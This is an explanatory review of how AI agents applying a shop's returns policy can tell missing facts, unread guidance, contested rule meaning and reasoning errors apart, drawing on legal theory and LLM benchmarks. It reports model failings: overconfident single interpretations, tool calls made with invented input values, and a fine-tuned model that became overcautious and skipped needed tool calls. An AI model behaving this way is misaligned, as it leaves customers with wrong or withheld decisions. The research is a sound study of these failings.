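# Missing facts, unknown rules and contested meaning: matching the remedy to the source of an AI system's uncertainty

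## Three gaps in applying a rule, and who can fill each

Many organisations now use AI systems to decide individual cases under written rules, such as a shop's returns policy, an insurer's terms or the conditions for a benefit. These systems commonly run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to read and write language from large amounts of text. The model takes in the rules and the customer's message, then replies or acts, for instance by issuing a refund. It is often uncertain which decision is right. How it should respond depends on the source of the uncertainty, because a person or document that can resolve one kind may be useless for another.

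An AI system applies a rule in four steps: it finds the facts of the case, finds the rules that govern it, decides what their words mean for facts like these, and acts. The steps overlap in practice, because the system has to read a rule to know which facts matter, but there can be a gap at any of the first three.

Suppose an AI agent handles returns for a shop that accepts items "in unused condition", and a customer wants to return a coffee machine. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases about retail returns, takes this clause from Amazon's return policy.

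A **missing fact** is a fact about the case that the system lacks and that the user or a record can supply. For example, the agent may not have been told whether the customer switched the machine on, which only she knows. For the delivery date, the shop's order record is a better source than her memory.

Now suppose she has already explained that she ran the machine once, with plain water, to see whether it heated up. The shop may have a staff guidance note on testing appliances that could settle the matter. If the agent has not read it, the agent has a gap of **missing rule knowledge**: a rule, definition, guidance note or earlier ruling exists, but the system has not read it or does not recall it. The note is in the shop's files, and the customer has probably never seen it, so asking her would not help.

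The agent may instead have read everything the shop has written on returns and found nothing about a coffee machine that has been run with plain water. One person may argue that the machine is used because it has done its job of heating water and pumping it through. Another may answer that using a coffee machine means making coffee, so this one can go back on the shelf after a wipe. Each is a **reading**, a defensible interpretation of the rule. If more than one reading is still defensible when the system has all the facts and all the existing guidance, the rule has a **contested meaning**. Someone with authority over the rule then has to choose between the readings, because more facts about the machine or further searching won't settle the question.

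### Why the words run out

Even carefully drafted rules can end up in this position. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of why in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), under the name **open texture**. General words have plain cases, on which everybody agrees, and doubtful cases, which share only some features of the plain ones. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly keeps out a motor-car, but it is unclear whether it keeps out roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Rules of interpretation reduce such doubts but cannot end them, because they too consist of general words that need interpreting. Longer drafting cannot end them either, Hart argued, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of circumstances and so have not fully settled their own aims. Whoever banned vehicles decided that quiet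 mattered more than letting cars in, but never decided whether it mattered more than children's enjoyment of toy cars. Whoever settles the doubtful case therefore makes "a choice between open alternatives". Likewise, a coffee machine in its sealed box is plainly unused, and one with a month of grounds in it is plainly used. Whoever wrote the shop's clause probably had such machines in mind, and may never have decided how much handling the shop would accept to keep a customer.

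If Hart is right, a system facing a contested meaning needs someone to make a decision, because no answer exists yet for it to find. His account also implies that this should be the exception. He thought rules were useful because people can apply them to the many ordinary cases without new direction from officials. An agent that referred every return to its managers would be treating clear cases as doubtful.

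### The rule owner

The **rule owner** is the person or body with authority to say what a rule means and to amend it. Hart described legislatures that set a broad standard, such as a "fair rate" for an industry to charge, and leave a specialist body to spell out what it requires. For a returns policy, the owner is usually the shop. Business Companion, a British guide to trading law for businesses, explains that a customer who changes her mind normally has no automatic right to return a purchase, and that a shop offering more than the law requires may attach conditions, such as requiring the goods to be unused. A shop that chose the condition can also say what it covers. The customer can't, because she is a party to the case and stands to gain or lose money.

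A single return can fall under both a shop's own clause and EU law, though. A consumer in the European Union who buys online or otherwise at a distance generally has 14 days to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. In its 2014 guidance on the Consumer Rights Directive, the European Commission advised buyers to handle goods only as they could in a shop, and noted that shoppers cannot normally try out kitchen appliances because real use leaves traces. But a buyer who goes further keeps the right to withdraw and owes only the value that the goods have lost. An agent that knew the shop's clause but not the directive might wrongly refuse this buyer, even though anyone can look up the rule. Relying on an old copy of the guidance is also risky, because the Commission replaced it with a new notice in December 2021.

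The shop cannot settle what the directive means. Courts do that, and a system can then look up their decisions. An earlier directive on distance selling required traders to give consumers certain information in writing or on another "durable medium", and it was open to argument whether a link to a web page qualified. The Court of Justice held that a link alone did not. The European Commission reported the judgment in its guidance, and added that a customer's private account on the trader's site could qualify if the trader cannot remove or change what it has uploaded there. A system applying that clause before the judgment would have faced a contested meaning, but a system unsure about web links afterwards only needed to look up the answer. A **ruling**, the owner's answer to a question about meaning, changes the gap from a contested meaning to an unknown rule for every later case.

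The remedy depends on who can supply what is missing. If a fact is missing, the agent asks the user or checks a record. If the agent doesn't know the rule, it looks up existing guidance (**retrieval**). If the rule's meaning is contested, the agent puts the question to the rule owner (**escalation**). Passing the conversation to any available person doesn't count as escalation here, because that person may have no more authority over the clause than the agent has.

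Public bodies already sort questions in roughly this way. The British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), gives written advice to taxpayers who cannot tell how tax law applies to them. HMRC's *Find out about the Non-Statutory Clearance Service* requires applicants to have read the relevant guidance or rung the helpline first. HMRC's tax manual page *Clearance arrangements* also puts reading the guidance before applying. If an application lacks information, HMRC may ask for it and allows 30 days for the reply. If officials see no genuine uncertainty, they explain why and direct the applicant to the relevant guidance. If there is real doubt about how the legislation applies, HMRC answers in writing, usually within 28 days. A clearance is only partly like a ruling, because it binds HMRC only towards the customer who received it, even if another customer's circumstances are identical.

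The service also shows that questions of fact and questions of meaning can be hard to separate. HMRC refuses to give clearances on matters of fact, such as whether certain activities constitute a business. Many people would call that a question about the meaning of the word "business". In Tax Adviser's *HMRC’s Non-Statutory and Statutory Clearance Services* (2019), committee members of the Chartered Institute of Taxation complained that HMRC increasingly attributed the uncertainty to the interpretation of the facts and so declined to answer. "Was the machine used?" could also be read as a question of either fact or meaning. A rough test is to imagine a complete film of the machine's week in the customer's kitchen. A fact is missing if the film would settle the question, but if two sensible people could watch all of it and still disagree, they disagree about the rule.

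Human organisations handle such disagreements through frontline discretion, escalation procedures, audits and precedent, according to Borkakoty and colleagues. They warn that an LLM agent may lack any comparable safeguard and overcommit to one interpretation. However, they count a policy statement as ambiguous if it permits more than one valid interpretation depending on context, which is broader than contested meaning. They worked from Amazon's public policy, and two experts checked each suspected ambiguity against that text. An internal staff note, if Amazon has one, could resolve some of the ambiguities they found. A clause that looks contested to someone with only the public policy may therefore be a retrieval problem for someone with access to Amazon's files.

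### What a single confidence score leaves out

A tempting design skips all this sorting. The agent computes one number for how sure it is, acts when the number is high and hands the case over when it is low. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, write the usual quantity as

U(x) = H(p(Y | x, θ, τ)),

where x is the input, Y the answer, θ the model's learned parameters, τ the procedure for picking words, and H the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over different answers. They grant that such scores help to rank answers and to decide when to abstain, but call them "not actionable", because the score does not identify the cause. The formula bears them out. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the answers, and whatever made those probabilities what they are has dropped out. An agent torn evenly between accepting and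 refusing the coffee machine has an entropy of one bit in every row below.

| Source of the 50% | The agent's position | What would settle the case |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | It has read a note under which switching a machine on counts as use, but does not know whether the customer did so | The customer's answer |
| Missing rule knowledge | It knows about the run with water, but has not read the shop's note on testing appliances | The note |
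| Contested meaning | It knows about the run and has read all the guidance, none of which covers plain water | A ruling from the shop |
| Reasoning error | It has everything it needs, but miscounts the days left for a return in half of its attempts | A correct count |

Applying the remedy from the wrong row leaves the 50% unchanged. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) provides direct evidence of one such mismatch. It reports that clarifying a question has little effect when the model's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge.

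A designer also can't count on the confidence score being low when it should be. Confidence in the narrow sense is the probability assigned to the leading answer, a cruder measure than entropy. A leading answer at 50% gives the same confidence whether it has one rival at 50% or five at 10% each, but the entropy is 1 bit in the first case and about 2.2 bits in the second. Entropy is the better way to detect missing information because, according to *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), it rises as information disappears from the input, while confidence stays high even as performance collapses.

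Uncertainty scores can also miss ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that underspecified questions drew lower uncertainty scores than questions the models got wrong. The models tended to settle on an arbitrary interpretation and answer as if no other existed. Scores that check whether repeated answers agree miss the problem for the same reason, since a model that always picks the same interpretation gives consistent answers. The paper tested unclear questions rather than unclear rules, but the retail cases show a similar pattern. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave four models the same ambiguous return cases, each model's answers matched each other more than they matched the other models' answers. One company's agent might refuse the coffee machine nearly every time while a competitor's accepts it nearly every time, and neither score would show that the clause was open to interpretation.

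The usual refinement is to split the score by source, but different uses of the word "ambiguity" cause trouble here. Taparia and colleagues pair ambiguous input with clarifying questions and knowledge gaps with retrieval. They use "ambiguous input" to mean a prompt that supports several interpretations, and the person who wrote the prompt can normally say which one they meant. But the customer did not write "unused condition", so an agent that files the clause under "ambiguity" and follows that pairing will ask her a question that the shop should answer.

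### Errors that no answer repairs

The last row of the table covers a different kind of problem, a **reasoning error**, in which the model has the facts, the rules and an agreed meaning but makes a mistake or is inconsistent in its own working. People also make such errors when no fact is missing and nobody disputes the rule, and the European Commission's 2014 guidance appears to contain one. Under the rule it describes, a withdrawal period that would end on a public holiday, Saturday or Sunday runs to the next working day. In its worked example, the period would end on 25 December 2014. The 25th and 26th were both public holidays in the United Kingdom, so the guidance extends the period to the 27th. But 27 December 2014 was a Saturday, so the period should have run to Monday the 29th.

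In language models, some of this is random noise. Taparia and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 model who voiced Gomez in a cartoon based on *The Addams Family*. It consistently gave the right name when it always took the most probable next word, but sometimes gave a wrong one when it drew words at random in proportion to their probability. Other errors are consistent, which makes them harder to catch. The same team tested whether uncertainty scores could pick out wrong answers, using a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On trivia questions, the best score reached 0.76. On school arithmetic problems, which contain all the facts needed, no score got above 0.60 and some fell well below 0.5. The team infers that these failures come more from confident but incorrect reasoning than from ambiguity or random sampling. The evidence is thin, because they tested two fairly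 small models and counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference, which is a poor way to grade a number. Still, the inference fits the task, since a model can make an arithmetic mistake without showing any uncertainty.

Asking, retrieval and escalation all bring in something from outside the model, but a model that already had the information it needed and still made a mistake can repeat it. If the customer restates her delivery date, the agent may still miscount the days. Better reasoning may help. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) suggests having the model write out its intermediate steps or search through several lines of reasoning, and a date calculator would be enough for the return window. The agent would first have to recognise that the error was its own, and models are poor at this. The same paper found that they tend to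 call the query ambiguous and seldom report a lack of capacity, so the shop's agent would question the customer about its own miscalculation.

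## How well language models name the source of their uncertainty

The finding that models tend to call the query ambiguous comes from ConfuseBench, the set of test cases in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*. ConfuseBench is the closest thing so far to a direct test of **routing**, which means choosing a remedy according to the source of the uncertainty. A model reads a hard query and some documents, then chooses whether to search for more documents, ask the user, or reason further. The options don't include asking a rule owner. The choice is correct if it addresses the source of uncertainty in that case.

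### How ConfuseBench assigned its labels

ConfuseBench contains 650 cases, 130 from each of five older datasets. HotpotQA and AmbigQA supply general-knowledge questions, ExpertQA and TechQA supply questions like those people ask an assistant, and ToolBench supplies tasks that need software tools. Each dataset contributes 50 cases of document scarcity, 50 of query ambiguity and 30 of limited capability.

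The builders labelled most cases by experiment. They first gave an LLM a query with documents that contained the answer. If it still answered wrongly, they attributed the failure to limited capability. If it answered correctly, they randomly removed some of those documents, added newly retrieved ones and tried again. They labelled a failure on this second attempt as document scarcity, because the model had answered correctly with the full set.

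For ambiguity, they used AmbigQA's ambiguous questions unchanged. They turned each query from the other four datasets into a graph of its entities and relations, had GPT-4o delete parts of the graph or make them vaguer, and converted the result back into a sentence. They kept a case if the model failed on the vaguer query but succeeded once given a clarification.

Labels made this way record which remedy resolves a case, so they guide a routing system better than an annotator's opinion does. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* calls AmbigQA's ambiguity labels subjective, and instead attributes uncertainty to ambiguity when the uncertainty falls sharply after a clarification. But the experimental label "limited capability" partly describes the model used to make the labels, because a query that one model can't answer may be easy for another.

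### Mostly, the models chose to ask

The table gives each model's overall accuracy and its **recall** for each source, meaning the share of cases with that source that the model identified. The last row shows the score of a program that always chooses "ask the user". It would be right in 38.5% of cases, because 50 of every 130 are ambiguous.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Recall: missing documents | Recall: ambiguous query | Recall: limited capability |
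|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2% | 39% | 70% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 19% | 76% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 7% | 91% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.4% | 12% | 85% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.5% | 10% | 94% | 10% |
| Llama-3-70B | 40.8% | 12% | 97% | 2% |
| Always "ask the user" | 38.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The best model beat the constant answer by 17 points. Llama-3-70B gave that same answer almost every time and beat it by two points. GPT-4o identified 76% of the ambiguous queries but only 19% of the cases that lacked a document. Its precision for ambiguity, the share of its "ask the user" choices that were right, was 41%. These figures imply that it chose to ask in roughly 460 of the 650 cases, although only 250 called for it.

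The overall and per-source figures do not quite match. Weighting GPT-4o's three recalls by the number of cases gives about 41%, but its overall figure is 49.4%. Several other models show a similar mismatch. This hardly affects the finding that models lean towards asking, because the lean is so large and consistent, but it makes the individual percentages less reliable.

One of the paper's examples suggests how this tendency arises. A model received a clear request for the best yoga class in New York and an irrelevant document about classes in London, and was liable to ask whether the user meant London. The retrieval had failed, but the model assumed the document was relevant and so doubted the request. A returns agent that retrieved a staff note about kettles could make the same mistake, asking the customer whether her coffee machine was really a kettle instead of searching again.

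The wording of the test prompt may also explain some of the models' reluctance to choose reasoning. It warns that the query may be ambiguous and the documents inadequate, but mentions the need for deeper thinking only as the last of the three options. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 49% to 57% and Mistral-7B's from 45% to 54%, but lowered Qwen2.5-72B's from 55% to 50%. A team that tuned its routing prompt on one model would therefore have to test it again after switching to another. The paper's own method, having the model write its follow-up question before choosing, helped every model on average.

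### Recognising ambiguity and raising it

ConfuseBench makes the model pick a remedy, but an agent talking to a customer can also simply answer, and models nearly always do. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. In one task, the model had to judge whether the question was ambiguous. In the other, it was asked to answer the question, and GPT-5 nano, a small model, recorded whether the reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

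GPT-4o classified 80.3% of the ambiguous questions (about 460) as ambiguous, but when it had to answer them, it responded to 0.5% (three) with a request for clarification. Across the ten models, between 0.2% and 4.9% of responses to ambiguous questions were requests for clarification, and refusals were just as rare.

The gap between judging and asking is large, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o reliably recognizes ambiguity, because the model also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous. Its accuracy is 59% when the two kinds of question count equally, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best of the ten models, a Claude Sonnet model, reaches 62%. AmbigQA also supplies rewrites that spell out one interpretation of each ambiguous question, and GPT-4o still judged about 65% of these to be ambiguous. GPT-4 erred in the other direction, accepting 94% of the clear questions but identifying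 only 15% of the ambiguous ones.

Su and Cardie requested a direct answer, which discourages questions. The models would probably have asked more often if a system prompt had invited them to. But many deployed agents are instructed to be helpful and resolve the customer's problem, which also discourages questions.

Retrieval made the models even less likely to ask. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but the Claude Sonnet model's rate of asking fell from 2.3% to 0.3% and the Claude Haiku model's from 4.9% to 2.4%. GPT-4o also got worse at spotting ambiguity when asked to judge it, dropping from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question is answerable. If that carries over to rules, an agent that has just found the returns policy may be less likely to notice that the customer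 has left out a fact the policy depends on.

Models ask too many questions in ConfuseBench and hardly any in the other benchmark, mostly because the two offer different options. ConfuseBench presents every query as hard to answer and leaves out the option of answering at once. When models have that option, they take it. A designer who adds a routing step to a shop's agent may therefore replace an agent that guesses with one that asks customers about things they cannot know.

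### When a tool is missing something

AI agents often search or act by calling a tool, a piece of software that needs certain inputs, such as an order number. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) tested whether models can distinguish between requests they can carry out, requests that lack an input and requests that no available tool can handle. They took questions that people had written for an older tool-use benchmark and made up to three versions of each. The original needed a tool call. The second left out one required input, so the model should ask for it. The third asked for something related that the tool could not provide, so the model should say that it could not help. Answering without a tool was always wrong, because every question needed live data, a database or something similar.

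On a sample of 300 questions, 100 per version, GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 64% of the time and GPT-4o 61%, against 33% for always giving the same response. The full test has 3,652 questions, and there the results by version tell more than the totals:

- When a required input was missing, Qwen2.5-72B asked for it in 64% of cases and called the tool anyway, with an invented value, in 34%. Llama 3.1 70B asked in 4% and called the tool in 95%.
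- When no tool could help, Qwen2.5-72B admitted this in 4% of cases. In 46% it asked the user for more information, which could not have helped.

In the second result, as in ConfuseBench, the model asked the user for something the user could not supply. Size made little difference, since the 3-billion, 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 all scored between 49% and 51%. Training had a larger effect. After Ross and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer correct responses over wrong ones, it admitted inability in 66% of cases where no tool fitted, up from 17%. But it also became too cautious, and called a tool in only 77% of the cases where it should have, down from 97%.

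The test questions are mostly sound, but a hand check of 100 synthetic ones found nine flawed ones, all among the 50 meant to be unanswerable. Some of the nine could be partly answered without a tool.

### Later models, and a more realistic mix

The models in ConfuseBench and *When2Call* all date from 2024 or earlier. The newest in *Knowing but Not Showing* are hard to date, because the paper lists its two Claude models as version 3.5 in the text and 4.5 in one table. None of the three papers tests the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may well do better, but the Qwen results are a reason not to assume that a more capable model is better at naming the source of its uncertainty without training for it.

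Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, provide more recent evidence from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. They sorted 19,022 steps in its conversations by where the missing information was, using AI help that they checked by hand. In 89.1% of the steps it was in the "world", meaning the company's records, policies and systems, and in the other 10.9% the user had to supply it.

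With such a mix, an agent that habitually asks will often choose the wrong source. An agent with the same recall for each source as GPT-4o had on ConfuseBench would choose correctly in only about a quarter of these steps, while one that always looked things up would be right in 89%. The comparison is rough because the two studies define their categories differently. For example, Li and colleagues count an order record as part of the world, though the delivery date in it is a fact about the case.

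They also tried a prompt-only router using Qwen3-8B (2025). Per task, it made 3.3 queries to the user and 3.5 to the company's side, so nearly half its queries still went to the user. Even so, 26% of tasks succeeded, compared with 17% without a router. On τ³-bench, a newer version of the benchmark, the same router made 1.3 queries to the user and 4.7 to the company's side. Over-asking therefore depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model. Success rates are only indirect evidence about routing, since an agent can choose the right source and then ask it a bad question.

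### The source that no test includes

None of these tests includes a case where the meaning of a rule is contested. Adding such cases without changing the answer options would make the tests worse, because every option would be wrong. ConfuseBench's prompt recommends asking the user if a query is ambiguous or has many answers, so a model that followed it would ask the customer what "unused condition" means. Li and colleagues treat policy constraints as facts to verify, so their verifier would reread a policy that does not settle the question. In *When2Call*, the model could honestly admit that it cannot answer, but it would not identify anyone who could help.

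AmbigQA's ambiguous questions do not test contested meaning, because the person asking can normally say which year, or which film called *Annie*, they meant. DRIP-R presents agents with unclear policy wording, but it does not mix those cases with cases of missing facts and unread guidance, so it cannot show whether an agent tells the three apart.

### A test for all three sources

A suitable test would hold the rule constant and vary only the gap. Matched questions of this kind already exist for other sources of uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* contains 539 triplets. The three questions in each triplet are about the same subject, but one has a single correct answer, one has several acceptable answers, and one gives too little context to answer. Human annotators checked every question, and a triplet was kept only if all three passed. *U-Space* (2026) uses pairs. In one pair, a shipment's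 cost is the sum of freight, duty and handling. The two versions differ only in the handling charge, which is 85 pounds in one and was never recorded in the other.

For the coffee machine, four versions would do. Suppose the shop has a staff note under which switching an appliance on counts as use.

1. *No gap.* The agent has the clause and the note, and the customer says that she ran the machine once with water. It should decide.
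2. *Missing fact.* The agent has the clause and the note, but the customer has not said whether she switched the machine on. It should ask her.
3. *Missing rule knowledge.* She says that she ran it, and the note is in the shop's files, but the agent has not read it. It should search.
4. *Contested meaning.* She says that she ran it, and the shop has never written anything on the point. The agent should escalate.

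The test needs to include the version without a gap because GPT-4o called most of AmbigQA's clear questions ambiguous. If every case were doubtful, a model could score well by calling questions ambiguous whether or not they were.

In versions 3 and 4, the agent sees the clause, the customer's account and no note, so it cannot know whether a note exists and could answer correctly only by luck. One solution is to give the agent a list of all the shop's guidance in every version. In version 3, the list includes an entry on testing appliances, which the agent has not opened. In version 4, the agent has read everything on the list.

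#### Checking the labels

To check each label, the builders would need to supply the customer's answer, the staff note or a ruling, one at a time, to see which one settles the case. In version 2, only the customer's answer should settle it. If the staff note also changes the outcome, that version has two gaps and needs rewriting. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a simple form of this check, running every task without tools to confirm how far each one depends on them.

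In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) copied the state of the environment at 1,036 points in simulated tasks. In each copy, they forced the agent to take a different kind of action: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. They then let the same agent finish and scored the 3,115 results for success, cost and unauthorised irreversible steps. A test covering all three sources of uncertainty would need to add consulting the rule owner as an action, with a ruling prepared in advance. It would also need several runs per action, because Liu and colleagues ran each only once and a single run can succeed or fail by chance.

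Repeated runs would also help with a problem that Taparia and colleagues point out, which is that sources of uncertainty overlap inside a model. For example, an ambiguous prompt can also make the model's choice of words more random. A case with only one gap can therefore produce signs of several kinds of uncertainty, and the label should describe the case rather than those signs.

To confirm that a case's meaning is contested, a test's builders must show that only a ruling would settle it. Showing that a ruling would settle it is not enough, because a ruling would settle almost any case. People who know the field should decide the case separately, with every fact and all the guidance available to them. If they disagree, each side should explain its reading from the text and say whether any further fact would change its mind. If one would, the case belongs under missing facts. They should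 then read each other's reasons and vote again, to remove disagreements caused by simple mistakes.

Two experts are too few to identify contested cases reliably. If each independently has a 5% chance of misjudging a clear case, they will disagree on about 9.5% of clear cases. With ten experts, and a rule that at least three must dissent from the majority, only about 1% of clear cases would be wrongly labeled "contested".

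#### Reading the scores

The results should appear as a confusion table that compares what each case needed with what the agent did. The figures below are invented, for an agent with the habits seen in existing tests. Each row has 100 cases, and the correct choices are in bold.

| What the case contained | Decided | Asked the customer | Searched | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | **80** | 15 | 5 | 0 |
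| Missing fact | 20 | **75** | 5 | 0 |
| Missing rule knowledge | 25 | 40 | **35** | 0 |
| Contested meaning | 45 | 40 | 5 | **10** |

The agent is right in 200 of 400 cases, an accuracy of 50%. Its recall ranges from 80% for cases without a gap to 10% for contested ones. It asked the customer 170 times (second column) and was right to do so 75 times, a precision of 44%. Its precision for escalation is 100%, because all ten questions it sent to the shop belonged there. A manager who saw only those ten would think escalation was working well, but the agent had decided 45 contested cases by itself and put another 40 to the customer.

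Overall accuracy becomes even less informative when the cases arrive in realistic proportions. Suppose that of 1,000 returns, 700 have no gap, 200 lack a fact, 80 depend on guidance the agent hasn't read, and 20 are contested. The same agent now makes the right choice in 740 cases, or 74%. If it never escalated a case to consult the shop about its own rule, it would score 73.8%, and if it escalated every contested case, it would score 75.8%. Recall for contested cases would rise from 0% to 100%, but accuracy would rise by only two points, a difference that a small change in how often the agent handles ordinary returns correctly would hide.

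## Methods for telling the three sources apart

When asked why they are unsure, models mostly cite a problem with the question. Several research teams have therefore looked for indirect evidence by changing the input, the model or the way it picks words, and checking how this affects the answers. Their methods partly separate unclear questions from missing knowledge. But none of the teams designed its method for written rules, and the methods tend to give contested clauses a label that points to the wrong remedy.

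### Trying out clarifications

If a question is unclear, the answer depends on what the asker meant. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, measure that dependence in three steps:

1. One model writes several possible clarifications of the input.
2. A second model answers the input repeatedly with each clarification attached, and the system groups answers that mean the same thing.
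3. The system averages the results into one blended distribution of answers and splits its entropy in two.

The split is

H(Y) = I(Y; C) + H(Y | C),

where Y is the answer and C the clarification. H(Y | C) is the average entropy that remains after a clarification. I(Y; C), the **mutual information**, is the part that a clarification would remove on average.

Suppose a customer who bought one coffee machine last spring and another last week asks whether she can return "the machine". The agent says yes 90% of the time if she means last week's and 10% of the time if she means last spring's. If both meanings are equally likely, the overall chance of a yes is 50%, which is 1 bit of entropy. Either clarification would leave 0.47 bits, since 90–10 and 10–90 splits have the same entropy. The ambiguity therefore accounts for 0.53 bits, just over half of the uncertainty, and asking her which machine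 she means would remove that part.

The team tested whether the first term could pick out ambiguous questions in a sample of 200 from AmbigQA, with GPT-3.5 answering. It scored 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The alternatives, which included plain entropy and asking the model directly, all scored about 0.55. When the team replaced the generated clarifications with AmbigQA's own, the score rose to 0.90. Much of the shortfall therefore came from poor clarifications, and an agent using this method can test only the clarifications it generates.

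The scores also depend on which model writes the clarifications. With GPT-4 writing them, clear questions averaged 0.28 and ambiguous ones 0.67. With a small Llama model trained for the job, the averages were 0.55 and 0.91. A cut-off of 0.5 falls between the two GPT-4 averages but below both Llama averages, so a team that changed the clarifying model would have to set the cut-off again.

In an experiment that comes closer to rules, Hou and colleagues had ChatGPT write ambiguous instructions, each with about 15 clear inputs, and clarified only the instruction. The method scored 0.81, or 0.97 with the correct clarifications. An instruction to a model is much like a rule, so a designer could use the same procedure to try out readings of "unused condition". But the team proposes letting the user pick a clarification, which a customer can't do for the shop's clause. The designer would need to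 record whether each clarification changed the customer's message or the shop's clause.

The second term is harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues treat it as an estimate of what the model does not know, but only by assuming that no other kind of irreducible uncertainty exists. In the example, the remaining 0.47 bits could come from a staff note that the agent has not read, a clause that can be read two ways or a miscounted return window.

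### Writing the follow-up question first

*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, which introduced ConfuseBench, has the model write a follow-up question about what is preventing it from answering before it names the source of its uncertainty. If the follow-up has one factual answer, the system searches for it. If several answers would fit, it asks the user. If the follow-up repeats the query or makes no sense, the model has probably failed to understand the query and should reason further.

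The model makes this judgement twice. If the two judgements differ, the system gives the model a made-up answer to the follow-up question and tells it to produce a different answer. For "Which city are you referring to?", a model given "New York" can easily offer "London", so the system should ask the user. For a request to find yoga classes in New York, the model will probably repeat the answer it was given because it has no other to offer, so the system should search.

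GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 56.9% when it wrote the follow-up first, and to 60.6% with the made-up answers added. Its recall changed more, falling from 76% to 36% for ambiguous queries and rising from 19% to 62% for missing documents. Based on the published precision and recall, it asked the user in about 140 of the 650 cases, down from about 460. It was right more often when it asked, but it now failed to ask about roughly 160 ambiguous queries.

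The real gain may be smaller, because ConfuseBench's overall scores and its recalls differ more here. Weighting GPT-4o's recalls by the number of cases gives a rise from 41% to 45%, while the overall scores rise from 49% to 61%. When the prompt included three worked examples, writing a follow-up first added nothing to GPT-4o's score. The made-up answers still raised it by six points, to 63.2%.

The procedure fails if the follow-up question is bad, so the team also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write better ones. Their method, InteractDPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. Ordinary DPO uses pairs prepared in advance, but in InteractDPO the model also writes new follow-up questions during training, and the system puts them to a search engine or to a GPT model playing the user. A follow-up that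 leads to a correct answer replaces the good example in the pair, and one that fails replaces the bad example.

GPT-4o then classified the cases using the small model's questions. Its accuracy was 54.3% before the small model was trained, 58.5% after ordinary DPO and 60.6% after InteractDPO. GPT-4o also scored 60.6% with its own questions, so a small model can learn to write follow-up questions about as useful as GPT-4o's. The live interaction added about two percentage points over ordinary DPO, or 14 of the 650 cases.

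With the coffee machine, the natural follow-up is "Does a run with plain water count as use?" Both "yes" and "no" fit, so the procedure sends the question to the customer, whether the shop had a note that the agent had not read or had never considered the point. The made-up answers help little, since anyone given "yes" can reply "no". The procedure counts the answers that would fit, but when the question is about a rule, where to send it also depends on who has the authority to answer it. A designer could add a check for authority, because a question about what the customer did looks quite different from a question about what the shop's words cover.

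### Reading the disagreements

A model's conflicting answers often include reasons, which may reveal why the answers conflict. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives the example of asking who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. The model sometimes answered Arthur Meighen, adding that he took office in July, and sometimes Robert Borden, adding that he served until July. The model had the relevant facts, and only the phrase "in 1920" was unclear.

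The method collects ten answers and computes their entropy. If the entropy exceeds 0.89, a second model reads all ten and attributes the uncertainty to an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap or both. When it finds a knowledge gap, it also names the missing fact, which the system can then look up. The prompt presents the answers as those of a man called Tom, because earlier research suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.

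To check the labels, the team clarified every uncertain question and measured how much the entropy fell. If the labels are right, it should fall most for the questions labeled "ambiguous".

| Questions and answering model | Ambiguous question | Both | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | 67% | 54% | 52% |
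| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The order is right every time, and it stayed the same when Llama 3 8B diagnosed its own answers. But the paper's claim that clarification has little effect on knowledge gaps is too strong, because clarification removed between a quarter and a half of the uncertainty in those cases. In the last row, the two labels differ by only four points. The labels provide some information about the source, but too little to route individual cases with confidence.

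Supplying missing facts helped some models more than others. The team took physics and chemistry questions on which each model was uncertain, looked up the concept the second model had named and added a short explanation. GPT-4o's accuracy on the physics questions rose from 30% to 72%, but Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. In a hand check of 40 questions, 23 answers were still wrong after the explanation, mostly because of slips in logic or calculation. The label "knowledge gap" had therefore also been applied to reasoning errors that no document could fix.

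If an agent explained its decisions, a second model could use the explanations as evidence about a rule. If the agent writes in five answers that the customer "probably switched it on" and in five that she "probably did not", a fact is missing. If it accepts in all ten that she ran the machine but gives different answers on whether heating water counts as use, the problem is in the clause or in the guidance on it. Under the existing labels, this would be an ambiguous question, so the second model would need more labels and a list of what the agent had read.

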